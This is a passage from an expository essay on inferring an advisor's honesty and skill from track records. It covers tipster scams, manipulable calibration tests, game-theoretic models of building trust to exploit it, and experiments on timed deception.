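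The ten letters are evidence of skill for the person who received them. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time makes ten correct calls in a row about 35% of the time. Under the tipster's scheme, each person on the list had a 1 in 1,024 chance of receiving ten correct letters. The letters therefore multiply the odds of skill by about 357. Someone who starts with a sensible view of tipsters should still not be convinced. If one in 100,000 tipsters who write to strangers can predict share prices this well, ten correct letters raise the probability of skill to only about 1 in 280.

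The calculation is different for somebody who hears of the tipster because of the perfect record. Suppose the tipster publishes the ten letters in an advertisement. The scheme guaranteed that someone would receive ten correct letters, so the tipster was certain to have a perfect record to advertise. A genuine forecaster who sent everyone the same predictions would have a perfect record only 35% of the time. For readers of the advertisement, the perfect record therefore favours the scheme over real skill by nearly 3 to 1.

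The same thing can happen without any fraud. If 1,024 people each guess independently for ten weeks, the chance that at least one of them is right every time is about 63%. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay applied this point to the stock market, arguing that if millions of people invest and 29 get rich, you have to count all the attempts before deciding that the 29 have skill. A fund company that starts a dozen funds, closes the ones that lose money and advertises the rest has the same advantage as the tipster.

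You can avoid most of this problem by counting only the advice you received yourself, starting with the first recommendation. The factory manager has seen every proposal the engineer made, so nobody has removed the failures from the record. But a manager who hired the engineer for a brilliant record at a previous firm should ask how many other candidates there were and who chose which projects to mention.

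### Passing a test in ignorance

Even a complete record can be hard to judge if the advisor speaks in probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is not wrong if the day stays dry. Over many days, however, you can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when the forecaster said 70%, on about 20% of the days when they said 20%, and so on. A forecaster who meets this standard is calibrated. A common way to measure it is

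C = Σ (n_p / t) × (r_p − p)²

where t is the number of days so far, n_p is the number of days on which the forecaster said p, and r_p is the fraction of those days on which it rained. The sum runs over all the forecasts used, and a calibrated forecaster's score approaches 0 over time.

Many people give probabilities that don't match how often the events happen. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time.

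But a forecaster can pass the test without knowing much. If wet and dry days alternate, someone who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated in the long run. Someone who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one is far more useful, yet has a slightly worse calibration score (0.01, where 0 is perfect).

A forecaster who knows the test can also choose forecasts just to pass it. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) illustrate this in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* with a test that only compares the average forecast with how often it rained. An ignorant forecaster says 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever their average forecast has been too low and 0% whenever it has been too high. After 100 days, their average differs from the frequency of rain by half a percentage point. If wet and dry days alternated, starting with a dry one, this forecaster would predict the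 wrong weather with certainty every day from the second onwards and still pass.

Calibration would catch that trick, because it rained on none of the days when the forecaster said 100%. Any fixed forecasting rule will be badly calibrated if it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can then get as close to perfect calibration as they like, whatever the weather does. This holds even if the weather depends on earlier forecasts, as long as it doesn't depend on that day's random draw.

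In their later survey, Foster and Vohra explain the proof by treating the weather as the forecaster's opponent in a game. A forecaster who knew how the opponent generates the weather, including any randomness, could work out the true chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest permitted figure. Over a long enough period, these forecasts would be almost calibrated. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the opponent could use. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster also has a single randomised strategy that does well against all of them, and using it doesn't require knowing how the weather is generated.

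*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that looking for a better test won't work within a very wide class of tests. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass it at least 95% of the time, on every possible sequence of weather.

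The reason is easiest to see in a one-day test. A forecaster who says 50% must pass whether it rains or not, because otherwise someone who correctly said 50% would fail half the time. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass by saying 50%. This doesn't work over many days, because a test can reject someone who said 50% every day during a month of daily rain. The ignorant forecaster then needs a randomised strategy, and Sandroni used a version of the minimax theorem to show that one exists. Keeping the test secret helps less than you might expect, because a forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of the tests they might face.

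Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no limit on how much data they collect. If forecasters announce only the next day's probability each day, an ignorant forecaster can do almost as well as one who knows the truth. Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can manipulate any such test that meets a mild mathematical condition.

### Ways round the theorems

The tester can do better by demanding a complete theory at the start, including the forecasts for Wednesday if Tuesday is wet and if it is dry. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test of this kind that ignorant forecasters cannot reliably pass. But the test may take an extremely long time to expose them, and even a complete theory of just two weeks of rain or no rain contains 16,383 separate forecasts.

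Another approach is to limit which theories the expert may offer. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) allows only theories under which an expert can learn from data and eventually has little left to learn. The expert must name a date by which they will be able to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An expert who knows the process can choose such a date and pass, but an ignorant one cannot reliably tell when they will have seen enough.

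Cheating may also take too much computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving very difficult computational problems. In one version, the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors, and forecasters fail if they did not give the correct factors a high probability. A forecaster who knows the process already knows the factors, but anyone else has to find them, which is generally far harder than multiplying them to check the answer.

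For a layperson, comparing rival forecasters is probably the most useful approach. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, consider the months in which one forecaster gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. The long-run frequency in those months cannot match both forecasts. They proved that a forecaster who knows the probabilities will pass a test based on such disagreements. An ignorant rival will fail it for all but a small set of possible processes, in a technical sense of "small". Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, give a test that can identify within a fixed time which of two experts is informed.

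Telling them apart can still take a while. If unemployment rises in 40 out of 100 such months, the record favours the first forecaster by about 9.6 to 1. The comparison is also less useful if neither forecaster knows anything. Foster and Vohra report in their survey that several ignorant forecasters can all pass a test meant to pick out the informed one, without coordinating. Two ignorant forecasters will almost never both pass Feinberg and Stewart's stricter test, but some real experts fail it too.

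These theorems are less alarming for everyday advice than they first appear. They concern advisors who give probabilities, and a roofer who says that a repair will stop the leak can't conceal ignorance by choosing percentages at random. They also assume that the tester knows nothing about how the world behaves. Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, uses a simple test to show how much this assumption matters. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 50% or more passes if it rains, and one who puts it lower passes if it doesn't. When the true chance is 50%, a forecaster who knows it passes half the time, no more often than a guesser. The theorists judge the test by that worst case. But if all probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common, a forecaster who knows them passes 75% of the time and a guesser 50%. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the forecaster knows the probabilities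 rather than guessing by 1.5, and ten in a row multiply them by about 58.

Silva's main model describes a charlatan whose good record is genuine. The priests at the oracle of Delphi had no contact with the gods, but they heard news from influential visitors. Suppose each visitor's news is useless alone but valuable when combined with the previous visitor's. In one of Silva's examples, a priest who remembers the last visitor is right 75% of the time. If a true prophet would also be right 75% of the time, no number of correct answers should change anyone's belief about which of the two they are consulting. The visitors still get good advice, so the deception does them little harm as long as they keep bringing news. The deception would matter more if they asked about something no visitor could know.

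### What good results reveal about motive

The same calculation applies to an exploiter who copies an honest advisor until the decisive moment, because one large betrayal may be worth more than many small ones. Let s be your initial probability that the advisor is an exploiter, and q the probability that an exploiter gives good advice on any one occasion. To keep things simple, suppose an honest advisor's recommendations always turn out well. After n good results,

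Pr(exploiter | n good results) = s × qⁿ / (s × qⁿ + 1 − s)

If an exploiter is still copying an honest advisor, q = 1 and the formula reduces to s, so a 10% suspicion stays at 10%, as the factory manager's did. If the exploiter cheats 20% of the time, q = 0.8, and the chance of ten good results in a row is only 10.7%. Ten good results then cut a 10% suspicion to about 1.2%, and twenty cut it to about 0.13%.

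In practice, you don't know which kind of exploiter you might be dealing with. Suppose you think that 5% of advisors are patient exploiters, 5% cheat 20% of the time and 90% are honest. Ten good results reduce the probability that your advisor is an exploiter from 10% to 5.8%, and about nine tenths of that 5.8% is the probability that they are a patient one. Further good results can't reduce the total below about 5.3%, so you learn most of what a track record can show about the advisor's motives from the first ten results.

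This matters for a large decision, on which any exploiter would cheat. If honest advice is worth 10 to you and you think there is a 10% chance that the advisor is an exploiter, you should follow the recommendation only if exploitation would cost you less than 90. If all exploiters cheated 20% of the time, ten good results would raise that limit to about 840. If all were patient, it would stay at 90. With the mixture of both types, it would rise to about 160, and no number of further good results could raise it above 180.

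Bad luck makes the record harder to interpret. Suppose honest advice succeeds 90% of the time, and an exploiter who cheats 20% of the time succeeds 72% of the time. Each success is as informative as before, since 0.72/0.9 is also 0.8. But a failure no longer proves exploitation, because it follows 10% of honest recommendations and 28% of the exploiter's. One failure multiplies the odds of exploitation by 2.8, which offsets the evidence from between four and five successes.

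A record can also conceal the risk of a large loss that nobody has deliberately timed. Foster and Vohra warn in their survey that fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a very large loss. If a strategy makes a small profit in 99 months out of 100 and loses nearly everything in the other one, about 55% of the managers who use it will get through five years without a bad month. Their clients will have seen 60 good monthly results, which give them almost no information about the possible loss.

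Good results are stronger evidence of honesty when the advisor had something to gain from giving bad advice. Suppose the engineer's cousin bids for a contract, a rival's offer is better, and the engineer recommends the rival. If an exploiter would have chosen the cousin nine times in ten, this one recommendation multiplies the odds that the engineer is honest by ten. Ten ordinary good results would raise the odds slightly less if an exploiter cheats 20% of the time. To weigh the recommendation correctly, the manager has to know about the cousin and be able to tell that the rival's offer was better. Even then, an exploiter who is waiting for a much bigger contract might recommend the rival too.

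## How can an advisor build trust in order to exploit it?

The factory manager had to guess how often an engineer who was a patient exploiter would cheat on ordinary proposals. Game theory can replace part of that guess with a calculation that compares what an exploiter gains from each lie with the future trust they lose by telling it. The economist Joel Sobel set out the basic version in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985).

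A principal makes a series of decisions, hearing from the same advisor before each one. The advisor knows the right choice and may be a friend, who wants exactly what the principal wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Some decisions matter much more than others, and both parties know the stakes before the advisor speaks. After each decision, the principal learns which choice was right, and therefore whether the advisor lied. An enemy can claim to be a friend as easily as a real friend can, so reliability, in Sobel's words, "can only be communicated through actions".

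Let p be the principal's probability that the advisor is a friend. A friend always tells the truth. If an enemy would lie about the present decision with probability q, the probability that the recommendation is true is

h = 1 − (1 − p)q

If the advice turns out to be true, the probability that the advisor is a friend rises from p to p/h. When q is 0, h is 1 and p does not change, as with the manager who stayed suspicious after any number of good proposals. But here q is not a guess, because it depends on the enemy's incentives. Lying does harm now but loses the principal's trust, while telling the truth helps the principal now but keeps that trust for later. So the enemy will tell the truth when little is at stake and lie when a lot is.

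### Two orders

Suppose the manager has to place one order this year and another next year. Two suppliers bid for each order, and only the engineer knows which one will prove unreliable. The manager can split an order between them, and loses the stake multiplied by the square of the unreliable supplier's share. With a stake of 100, the manager loses 100 by giving that supplier the whole order and 25 by splitting it equally. The manager does best to give the supplier the engineer recommends a share equal to the probability that the recommendation is true. An engineer who is an enemy wants the manager to lose as much as possible.

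The manager thinks there is an 80% chance that the engineer is a friend. This year's stake is 10 and next year's is 100. Next year's order is the last, so an enemy will have no further use for the manager's trust and will lie. The manager knows this but still gives the recommended supplier 80% of the order, to match the chance that the engineer is a friend. If the engineer is an enemy, the manager loses 100 × 0.8² = 64. A manager who had caught the engineer lying this year would ignore the advice, split the order equally and lose only 100 × 0.5² = 25. Keeping the manager's trust until next year is therefore worth 39 to an enemy. A lie this year would gain at most 10, so an enemy tells the truth this year and lies next year.

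The manager can safely follow this year's recommendation in full, even if it comes from an enemy. But the manager learns nothing from its success about whether the engineer is a friend, so the probability of that remains 80% next year. Listening is still worthwhile, because the manager loses 16 on average over the two orders, compared with 27.5 for someone who ignores the engineer and splits both orders equally.

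The result changes if this year's order is larger. The table keeps next year's stake at 100.

| This year's stake | Chance that an enemy lies this year | Share for the recommended supplier this year | Probability of a friend after a true recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 67.5 | 50% | 90% | 89% |
| 150 | 100% | 80% | 100% |

In the middle row, the enemy has to be unpredictable. If the manager expected every enemy to wait, a lie this year would gain 67.5 and forfeit only 39, so enemies would lie. If the manager expected every enemy to lie, one true recommendation would prove that the engineer was a friend. The manager would then trust next year's advice completely, which would be worth 75 to an enemy, while lying this year would gain only about 40, so enemies would tell the truth. The gain and the loss are equal, at about 54 each, only when an enemy is equally likely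 to lie or tell the truth.

The manager should therefore start discounting the advice well before this year's order is as important as next year's. In this example, an enemy is certain to wait only if

this year's stake / next year's stake ≤ p² − 1/4

The limit is 39% of next year's stake when p is 80%, 56% when p is 90%, and 11% when p is 60%. An enemy whom the manager already trusts highly will pass up larger opportunities, because they have more to lose.

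If the manager thinks the chance that the engineer is a friend is below 50%, an enemy is never certain to wait, however small the first order. Suppose the chance is 40%, and the stakes are 10 and 100 again. If all enemies told the truth this year, the manager would still be at 40% next year and would ignore the engineer, so an enemy would gain nothing by waiting and might as well lie now. In equilibrium, enemies lie about this year's order 44% of the time, and the manager gives the recommended supplier about 73% of it. A true recommendation raises the probability of a friend to about 54%, which is just enough to make the engineer worth listening to next year. A small early success is therefore evidence of honesty only if the manager doubted the engineer beforehand. This is a problem for anyone who plans to start with small stakes and raise them as the successes accumulate.

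The enemy's patience matters too. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the value of a payoff next period as a fraction of the same payoff now. An enemy who sees a 50% chance of leaving the firm before next year's order should count only half of that order's payoff. If this year's stake is 30 and p is 80%, an enemy who is sure to stay will wait. One with a 50% chance of leaving will lie about 40% of the time, provided the manager allows for the possible departure. If the manager doesn't know about it, the manager will follow the recommendation in full and the enemy will lie every time.

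### How long the pretence can last

An enemy may behave well for a long time when there are more decisions to come. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a five-period hiring example, using a model from the same family as Sobel's. Each period, a board chooses someone for a post such as the chair of a trade union club. A dull but safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board. An abler candidate is worth 1 if they follow the board's policy and 0 otherwise. The board sees a one in three chance that the abler candidate shares its aims. Otherwise the candidate is a radical, who gets 3 from holding the post and following a radical policy, 2 from holding it and following the board's policy, and 1 from staying radical without the post.

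If the board were hiring for a single period, it would choose the safe candidate, because the abler one has a 1/3 chance of being sincere, below the 1/2 at which the board would be indifferent. Over five periods, it appoints the abler candidate for the first four. A radical follows the board's policy for three periods, follows it with probability 1/2 in the fourth, and does not follow it in the fifth. After three good periods, the board still puts the chance of sincerity at 1/3, because a radical would have behaved the same way. A good fourth period raises it to 1/2, and the board then picks between the candidates at random.

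The radical has no reason to do anything else. Following the radical policy in the fourth period gives 3, and then 1 after losing the post. Waiting gives 2, and then an even chance of 3 or 1, so both plans are worth 4. The board expects about 4.2 over the five periods, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. It even benefits from not knowing whether the candidate is a radical, because if it knew that he was, it would choose the safe one every time.

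Every period matters equally in this example, and the radical turns on the board only because the relationship is about to end. In Sobel's model, an important enough decision can also lead an advisor to turn on the principal in the middle of a relationship. Either way, the principal may get years of good service from someone who means them harm. Sobel saw this as one reason people can sustain long-term arrangements without binding contracts. This is a benefit, but the principal has to take care that the last decision isn't worth more than all the others together.

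### Passing as unlucky

In Sobel's model, one lie exposes an enemy. A friend never lies or makes a mistake, so false advice has probability 0 from a friend, and Bayes' rule reduces p, the probability that the advisor is a friend, to 0. Later good behaviour cannot raise p, because odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. The principal has no reason to listen to further advice, because if the principal acted on it, the enemy would say whatever made that action wrong.

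*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisors who make honest mistakes because their own information is unreliable. It focuses on financial markets, where a newsletter writer with good private news about a company might tell readers to sell, then buy the shares cheaply. If the shares go up, readers can't tell whether the writer lied or was wrong. Benabou and Laroque found that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly in this way "without ever being fully found out".

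The more often honest writers are wrong, the less a lie damages a liar's reputation. In an invented example, readers start at odds of 9 to 1 that a writer is honest, and expect an opportunist to lie about this particular share. If honest writers are right 99% of the time, an opportunist is 99 times as likely as an honest writer to give wrong advice, so after wrong advice the odds of honesty fall to 1 to 11. If honest writers are right 90% of the time, the odds fall only to even, and if they are right 60% of the time, only to 6 to 1.

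However, a liar may do better where honest advisors are usually right but known to make mistakes than where they are often wrong, because people follow poor advice less. Suppose the manager in the two-supplier example is sure the engineer is honest. If honest engineers are right 90% of the time, the manager gives the recommended supplier 90% of the order, and an enemy who lies instead of telling the truth increases the manager's expected loss by 64% of the stake. If honest engineers are right only 60% of the time, the manager splits the order more evenly, and lying increases the expected loss by only 4% of the stake.

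Even there, a liar who gets greedy will lose most of their reputation. Suppose honest writers are right 90% of the time, and an opportunist who lies about every fourth share is right 70% of the time. If seven of a writer's first ten recommendations are right, odds of 9 to 1 that the writer is honest fall to about 2 to 1. If 21 of the first thirty are right, the odds fall to about 1 to 11. They never reach zero, but to keep their readers, the opportunist has to lie less often or save the lies for the shares that matter most. The economist Stephen Morris (1997) describes the bad advisor in these models as sometimes telling the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lying to exploit it.

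In a 1989 version of their paper, Benabou and Laroque concluded that when people can't easily verify whether announcements are truthful, it may be necessary to restrict trading by insiders. A newsletter writer who isn't allowed to trade a company's shares has much less reason to lie about them, so this remedy doesn't rely on readers becoming better judges.

### When every advisor is tempted

The models of Sobel and of Benabou and Laroque assume that good advisors tell the truth. Morris dropped this assumption because honest advisors may shade their advice to protect their reputations. In *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), the economist Harry Pei dropped it because almost everyone can gain something by letting down a person who trusts them.

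In Pei's model, a seller deals with a long line of buyers. Each buyer can buy only once but knows how every earlier sale turned out. If a buyer doesn't trust the seller, there is no sale and both get 0. If the buyer trusts the seller, careful work gives the buyer b and the seller 1 − θ, while careless work loses the buyer c and gives the seller 1. The seller therefore saves θ by being careless. This saving is above zero for every seller, and only the seller knows how large it is. An advisor is in the same position if they can skip the research behind a recommendation and still charge the same fee.

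Buyers will trust a seller if the chance of careful work is at least c/(b + c), which is one half if a buyer loses as much from a bad purchase as they gain from a good one. In that case, sellers would like to commit to careful work exactly half the time, since buyers would still come and the seller would average 1 − θ/2, but no seller can make this commitment credibly. If buyers know a seller's θ, the seller can average at most 1 − θ, the same as from doing careful work every time.

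Pei proved that a patient seller can do better when buyers are uncertain about θ than when they know it, unless the seller has the lowest θ that buyers think possible. The most a seller can average is what they would get by commitment, multiplied by a factor that depends only on that lowest θ. Suppose buyers think θ may be 0.2 or 0.6. The seller with 0.2 gains nothing from the uncertainty and gets 0.8. Commitment would have given them 0.9, so the factor is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The seller with 0.6 would get 0.7 by commitment, so they can get about 0.62, compared with only 0.4 if buyers knew their θ. The proportion of sellers with the low θ doesn't affect the result, as long as buyers think there are some and the seller is patient enough.

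To show that sellers can reach these payoffs, Pei constructed equilibria in which they build a reputation, exploit it and rebuild it. Buyers begin by trusting the seller and slowly learn what kind of seller they have. During this time, even the best kind, the seller with the lowest θ, is sometimes careless. The others are careless more often, and they are always careless whenever buyers are almost certain that they have the best kind. Because the best sellers also have lapses, a lapse damages a reputation without destroying it, and careful work can repair it. If b and c are equal, sellers whose θ is neither the highest nor the lowest do careful work half the time in the long run. Eventually buyers stop learning, and from then on no seller can profit from the buyers' uncertainty.

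In Benabou and Laroque's model, a liar's false advice can be mistaken for an honest advisor's error. In Pei's, a careless seller's lapse can be mistaken for that of a seller who is careless less often. This makes a lapse harder to interpret, and clients who dismissed an advisor for the first one might soon run out of advisors. Buyers in Pei's model know that the seller may be about to let them down, and they buy only when the chance of careful work is high enough to justify it. Pei's results also describe the best that sellers can hope for. In other equilibria, nobody ever trusts the seller and the seller earns nothing.

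### A score that counts only detected lies

All these principals work out what the advisor's record means themselves, but online shoppers usually just look at a score. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) studies how a seller would manage a score that misses some of the seller's lies.

In their example, a seller of refurbished phones knows which phones are bad. The seller can admit that a phone is bad, in which case nobody buys it, or describe it as excellent. An admission raises the seller's score. A lie lowers the score if somebody detects it, perhaps through an inspection or a mystery shopper, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Sales of good phones also leave it unchanged, because they don't show what the seller does with bad ones. Each new entry moves the score slightly, so recent behaviour counts for more than old.

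If the seller lies about a fraction u of the bad phones and a fraction γ of the lies come to light, the score settles around

r = (1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

If a seller lies about half of 100 bad phones and 30% of the lies come to light, the record contains 50 admissions and 15 lies. The seller's score is 50/65, or 77%, despite being honest only 50% of the time, because the other 35 lies were never discovered. The gap between score and actual honesty is widest when the seller lies about 65% of the bad phones, which makes the seller honest 35% of the time with a score of 65%.

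The buyers in the model all take the score at face value. They differ in how cautious they are, so a higher score persuades more of them. In the standard case, 30% of the phones are good and a typical buyer loses as much on a bad phone as they gain on a good one. An honest seller with 100 phones sells the 30 good ones. A seller who calls every phone excellent gets a score of 0 and also sells 30, because only 30% of buyers will take the risk. But a seller who lies about half of the bad phones describes 65 phones as excellent and has a score of 77%, which persuades 65% of buyers. This seller sells about 42 phones, which is 41% more than a seller who always lies or always tells the truth.

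Arcaklioglu and Eksin also consider a market in which every buyer knows what share of lies goes undetected, and the extra sales disappear. A buyer who knows that only 30% of lies are detected can work backwards through the formula from a score of 77% to find that the seller lies about half of the bad phones. Only 46% of buyers will then believe a description of "excellent", and the seller is back to 30 sales. They proved that when buyers make this correction, no strategy beats the better of always telling the truth and always lying, at least when the score moves slowly. All the profit from managing the score comes from undetected lies that buyers fail to allow for. When buyers take the score at face value, managing it adds about 34 sales per 100 phones if 5% of lies are detected, 12 if 30% are and 2 if 80% are.

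The correction is easy to make, but it requires knowing what share of lies come to light, and most buyers don't know this. A seller with a score of 95% lies about roughly 15% of the bad phones if 30% of lies come to light, and roughly 34% if only 10% do. The same applies to any record of proven misconduct, such as a professional body's list of upheld complaints.

### Why build-and-exploit cycles often don't pay

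Arcaklioglu and Eksin found that a dishonest seller who repeatedly pushes the score up to 95% and then lies until it falls to 50% earns no more than one who keeps it at the best single level, which is 77% in the standard case. Each lie reduces the seller's credibility, which they then have to restore by admitting to bad phones, and what they lose by doing so cancels the gain from lying. A full cycle returns the score to where it started, after much of the time at levels that were too high or too low. The proof covers every possible strategy when the score moves slowly. When it moves faster, cycles could in principle gain a little, but in simulations a simple rule came within 0.2% of the best strategy the researchers could compute.

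Under that rule, the seller tells the truth whenever the score is below a cutoff near 77% and lies whenever it is above. The score hardly moves, even though the seller constantly switches between honesty and lying. Someone watching for a dramatic rise and fall in the score would therefore see nothing wrong.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin identify two situations in which wider swings are profitable. The first is when switching between honesty and lying is costly, for example because it requires a new marketing campaign. The seller then does better to switch rarely, which gives the score time to drift up and down. They support this with simulations but have not proved it. The second is when demand is seasonal. A seller can admit to bad phones in the quiet months, when few people are buying, and lie in the run-up to Christmas. Sobel's enemy does the same, telling the truth when little is at stake and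 lying when a lot is. The ordinary phone model rules this behaviour out by making every sale equally valuable.

Managing the score is profitable because some buyers are naive, but this doesn't explain why cycles fail, since cycles also gain nothing against buyers who correct the score. Cycles fail because the scoring rule is fixed, switching carries no penalty, and each additional lie brings in as much as the one before it. An advisor with a score of 77% persuades the same number of buyers whether the score is rising or falling.

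Fully rational buyers would care about the difference. Arcaklioglu and Eksin contrast their result with earlier models in which such buyers see only part of the seller's record, and reputations do rise and collapse. Suppose buyers can see only the last five sales, and the seller lied in one of them. They know the seller is willing to lie, but they may reason that the seller will behave until that sale drops out of view, so it is safe to buy now. Once the record is clean, the seller looks just like an honest one and has the most to gain from lying. The buyers' own reasoning therefore makes it worthwhile for the seller to build up a reputation and then exploit it. In Pei's model, rational buyers see the whole record, but the seller still goes through such phases because buyers never quite know how tempted the seller is to lie.

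So the finding that cycles are unprofitable applies best to platforms with a mechanical score, many similar transactions and customers who rarely check what the score is based on. It applies less well to the factory manager, who has one engineer, remembers particular proposals and thinks about motives. Experiments can test whether people in the manager's position reason as carefully as these models require.

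The phone seller's goal also matters. Arcaklioglu and Eksin measure success by average sales over an indefinitely long period, so a one-time gain does not count. In their simulations, a seller who let a starting score of 95% fall to 77% made about seven extra sales along the way. That gain is small because each sale is one phone. An engineer with the same reputation, who plans to leave after recommending the builder of a new plant, could exploit all of that trust in one recommendation.

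## Do people fall for advisors who build trust and then betray it?

In Sobel's model, the principal knows that a trusted advisor may be waiting to betray them on the most important decision, and discounts the advice when that decision comes. *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) tested whether people do this. One of its examples is the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network in the Second World War. German counter-intelligence captured several of the network's radio transmitters and went on sending Moscow accurate and important reports, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false one at a key moment. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's leader warned Moscow.

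In the experiment, a sender and a receiver play for twenty periods. Each period, a computer picks 0 or 1 at random and shows it only to the sender. The sender then tells the receiver that the number is 0 or 1, and may lie. The receiver answers with any number from 0 to 1 and loses the square of the distance between that answer and the computer's number. A receiver who hears "1" and thinks there is a 70% chance that it is true does best to answer 0.7. At the end of each period, the receiver finds out whether the sender lied.

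The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's answer was from the truth. Ettinger and Jehiel made the human senders lie in about half of the twenty periods but let them choose when, because they wanted to study the timing of lies rather than people's reluctance to lie. Receivers knew how many senders were machines and how often the others lied. In the basic version, they did not know what the human senders were paid for.

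Of the human senders, 28% told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period, compared with 14% in equilibrium. The equilibrium share is low because receivers would distrust the fifth message if many more senders waited until then to lie, and senders would then do better to lie earlier. Those who waited earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner. In equilibrium, both groups would have earned the same.

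Waiting until the fifth message to lie was profitable because receivers trusted that message too much. After four true messages, they answered on average as if the fifth had about a 71% chance of being true. The real chance was close to half, because out of 100 senders, 20 were machines and about 22 were people who told the truth four times and then lied. Almost no human sender told the truth all five times.

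Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by supposing that most receivers reason too simply. Such a receiver knows that human senders lie half the time and assumes that they decide each time as if by tossing a coin. A human sender would then tell the truth four times in a row only one time in sixteen. By Bayes' rule, four true messages raise the probability that the sender is a machine from 20% to 80%, so the receiver thinks the fifth message is 90% likely to be true. The arithmetic is correct, but the receiver has overlooked the possibility that a human sender is telling the truth at first and waiting to lie later.

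The receivers' answers support this explanation. Among those who had heard four true messages, 57% increasingly trusted the sender through the fifth period. Another 24% increasingly trusted the sender until the fourth period and then became cautious. The cautious receivers could expect 695 points over the first five periods, compared with 615 for the trusting ones.

### When receivers learn to expect it

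Ettinger and Jehiel also changed the rules to see whether senders would respond as the equilibrium predicts. The table gives the share of human senders who told the truth four times and then lied.

| Version of the game | Equilibrium prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 14% | 28% |
| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Only one sender in ten is a machine | 7.5% | 25% |
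| Receivers know what senders earn money for | 14% | 19% |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 5% |

Their own theory, in which three quarters of players reason in the simple way, predicts about 27% in every row. They chose that fraction to fit the basic version, so the theory's success there is weak evidence for it. It also predicts well when machines are rarer, where the equilibrium prediction is far too low. The equilibrium prediction is closer when the fifth period counts ten times as much. But in equilibrium more senders should wait in that version than in the basic one, and fewer did. Neither theory explains why so few waited when the game ended after the fifth period. Senders in that version seem to have lied more or less at random.

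Receivers who had been fooled once were harder to fool again. Each person played the whole game five times with different partners. In the last two games of the basic version, 30% of receivers who had already met a sender who waited became cautious in the fifth period, compared with 3% of those who had not. When receivers also knew what senders were paid for, the figures were 60% and 17%. In those sessions, waiting was clearly more profitable in the first two games, but not in the last three.

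So this deception works best on people who have not seen it before and do not know the advisor's motives. Someone facing a single large decision, such as a family choosing a builder for their only house, may never get the chance to use what they learn from being deceived. Ettinger and Jehiel do not show how common such advisors are, since they gave the human senders a reason to do harm and made them lie. Behaviour was much the same in a variant where senders could lie as often as they liked. Receivers also had an advantage over the factory manager, because they knew in advance which decision would matter most and learned after every message whether it was true.

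### Advisors who hold back

The human senders in that experiment had one large prize to wait for, while the advisors in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) repeatedly faced a smaller temptation. Five investors each have 7 points and decide whether to invest them. Anyone who invests receives one point for each person who invests, plus a quality score from 0 to 5. If all five invest, each gets 9 points when the quality is 4, but 6 when it is 1, which is less than the 7 they would have kept.

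An advisor sees an estimate of the quality that is usually right 80% of the time, and tells all five investors either to invest or not to. Unless the quality is 0, the advisor earns 10 points if everyone invests and 2 otherwise. When the quality is 1, the advisor therefore gains 8 points by persuading all five to invest, but each investor loses one point.

An advisor who cared only about the current round would recommend investing whenever the estimate was above 0. Over twenty rounds, 12 of the 84 advisors in the main sessions consistently did so. Another 44 consistently recommended it only at some higher estimate, and 28 followed no clear rule. Some restraint also seemed to increase advisors' earnings. In groups that had been reluctant to invest before they had an advisor, advisors who held back only at estimates of 0 and 1 were more than twice as likely as the others to earn above the median.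 Advisors who were more cautious than this did worse, because they passed up investments that would have helped everyone.

Investors punished bad advice only briefly. After an advisor recommended investing and the quality turned out to be 0 or 1, fewer investors followed the next two recommendations to invest, but the effect had largely faded by the third.

Advisors with a bad record also had less influence on new investors. After twenty rounds, each advisor moved to five new investors, who could see the earlier results. Advisors who had never given bad advice persuaded an average of 4.08 of the five to invest, while those who had given it at least twice persuaded 2.92. Some of this gap could exist because the same advisors kept giving bad advice. But Cooper and colleagues found that advisors also lost followers for bad advice based on estimates that were wrong by chance. Investors could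 not easily tell whether bad advice came from bad luck or greed.

In another set of sessions, a computer recommended investing at every estimate above 0. Investors knew that it followed a fixed rule but not which rule. They followed its advice 67% of the time, compared with 80% for human advisors in otherwise identical sessions. After adjusting for differences in luck and in the groups' earlier behaviour, Cooper and colleagues found that the computer's rule earned advisors no more than human judgement did.

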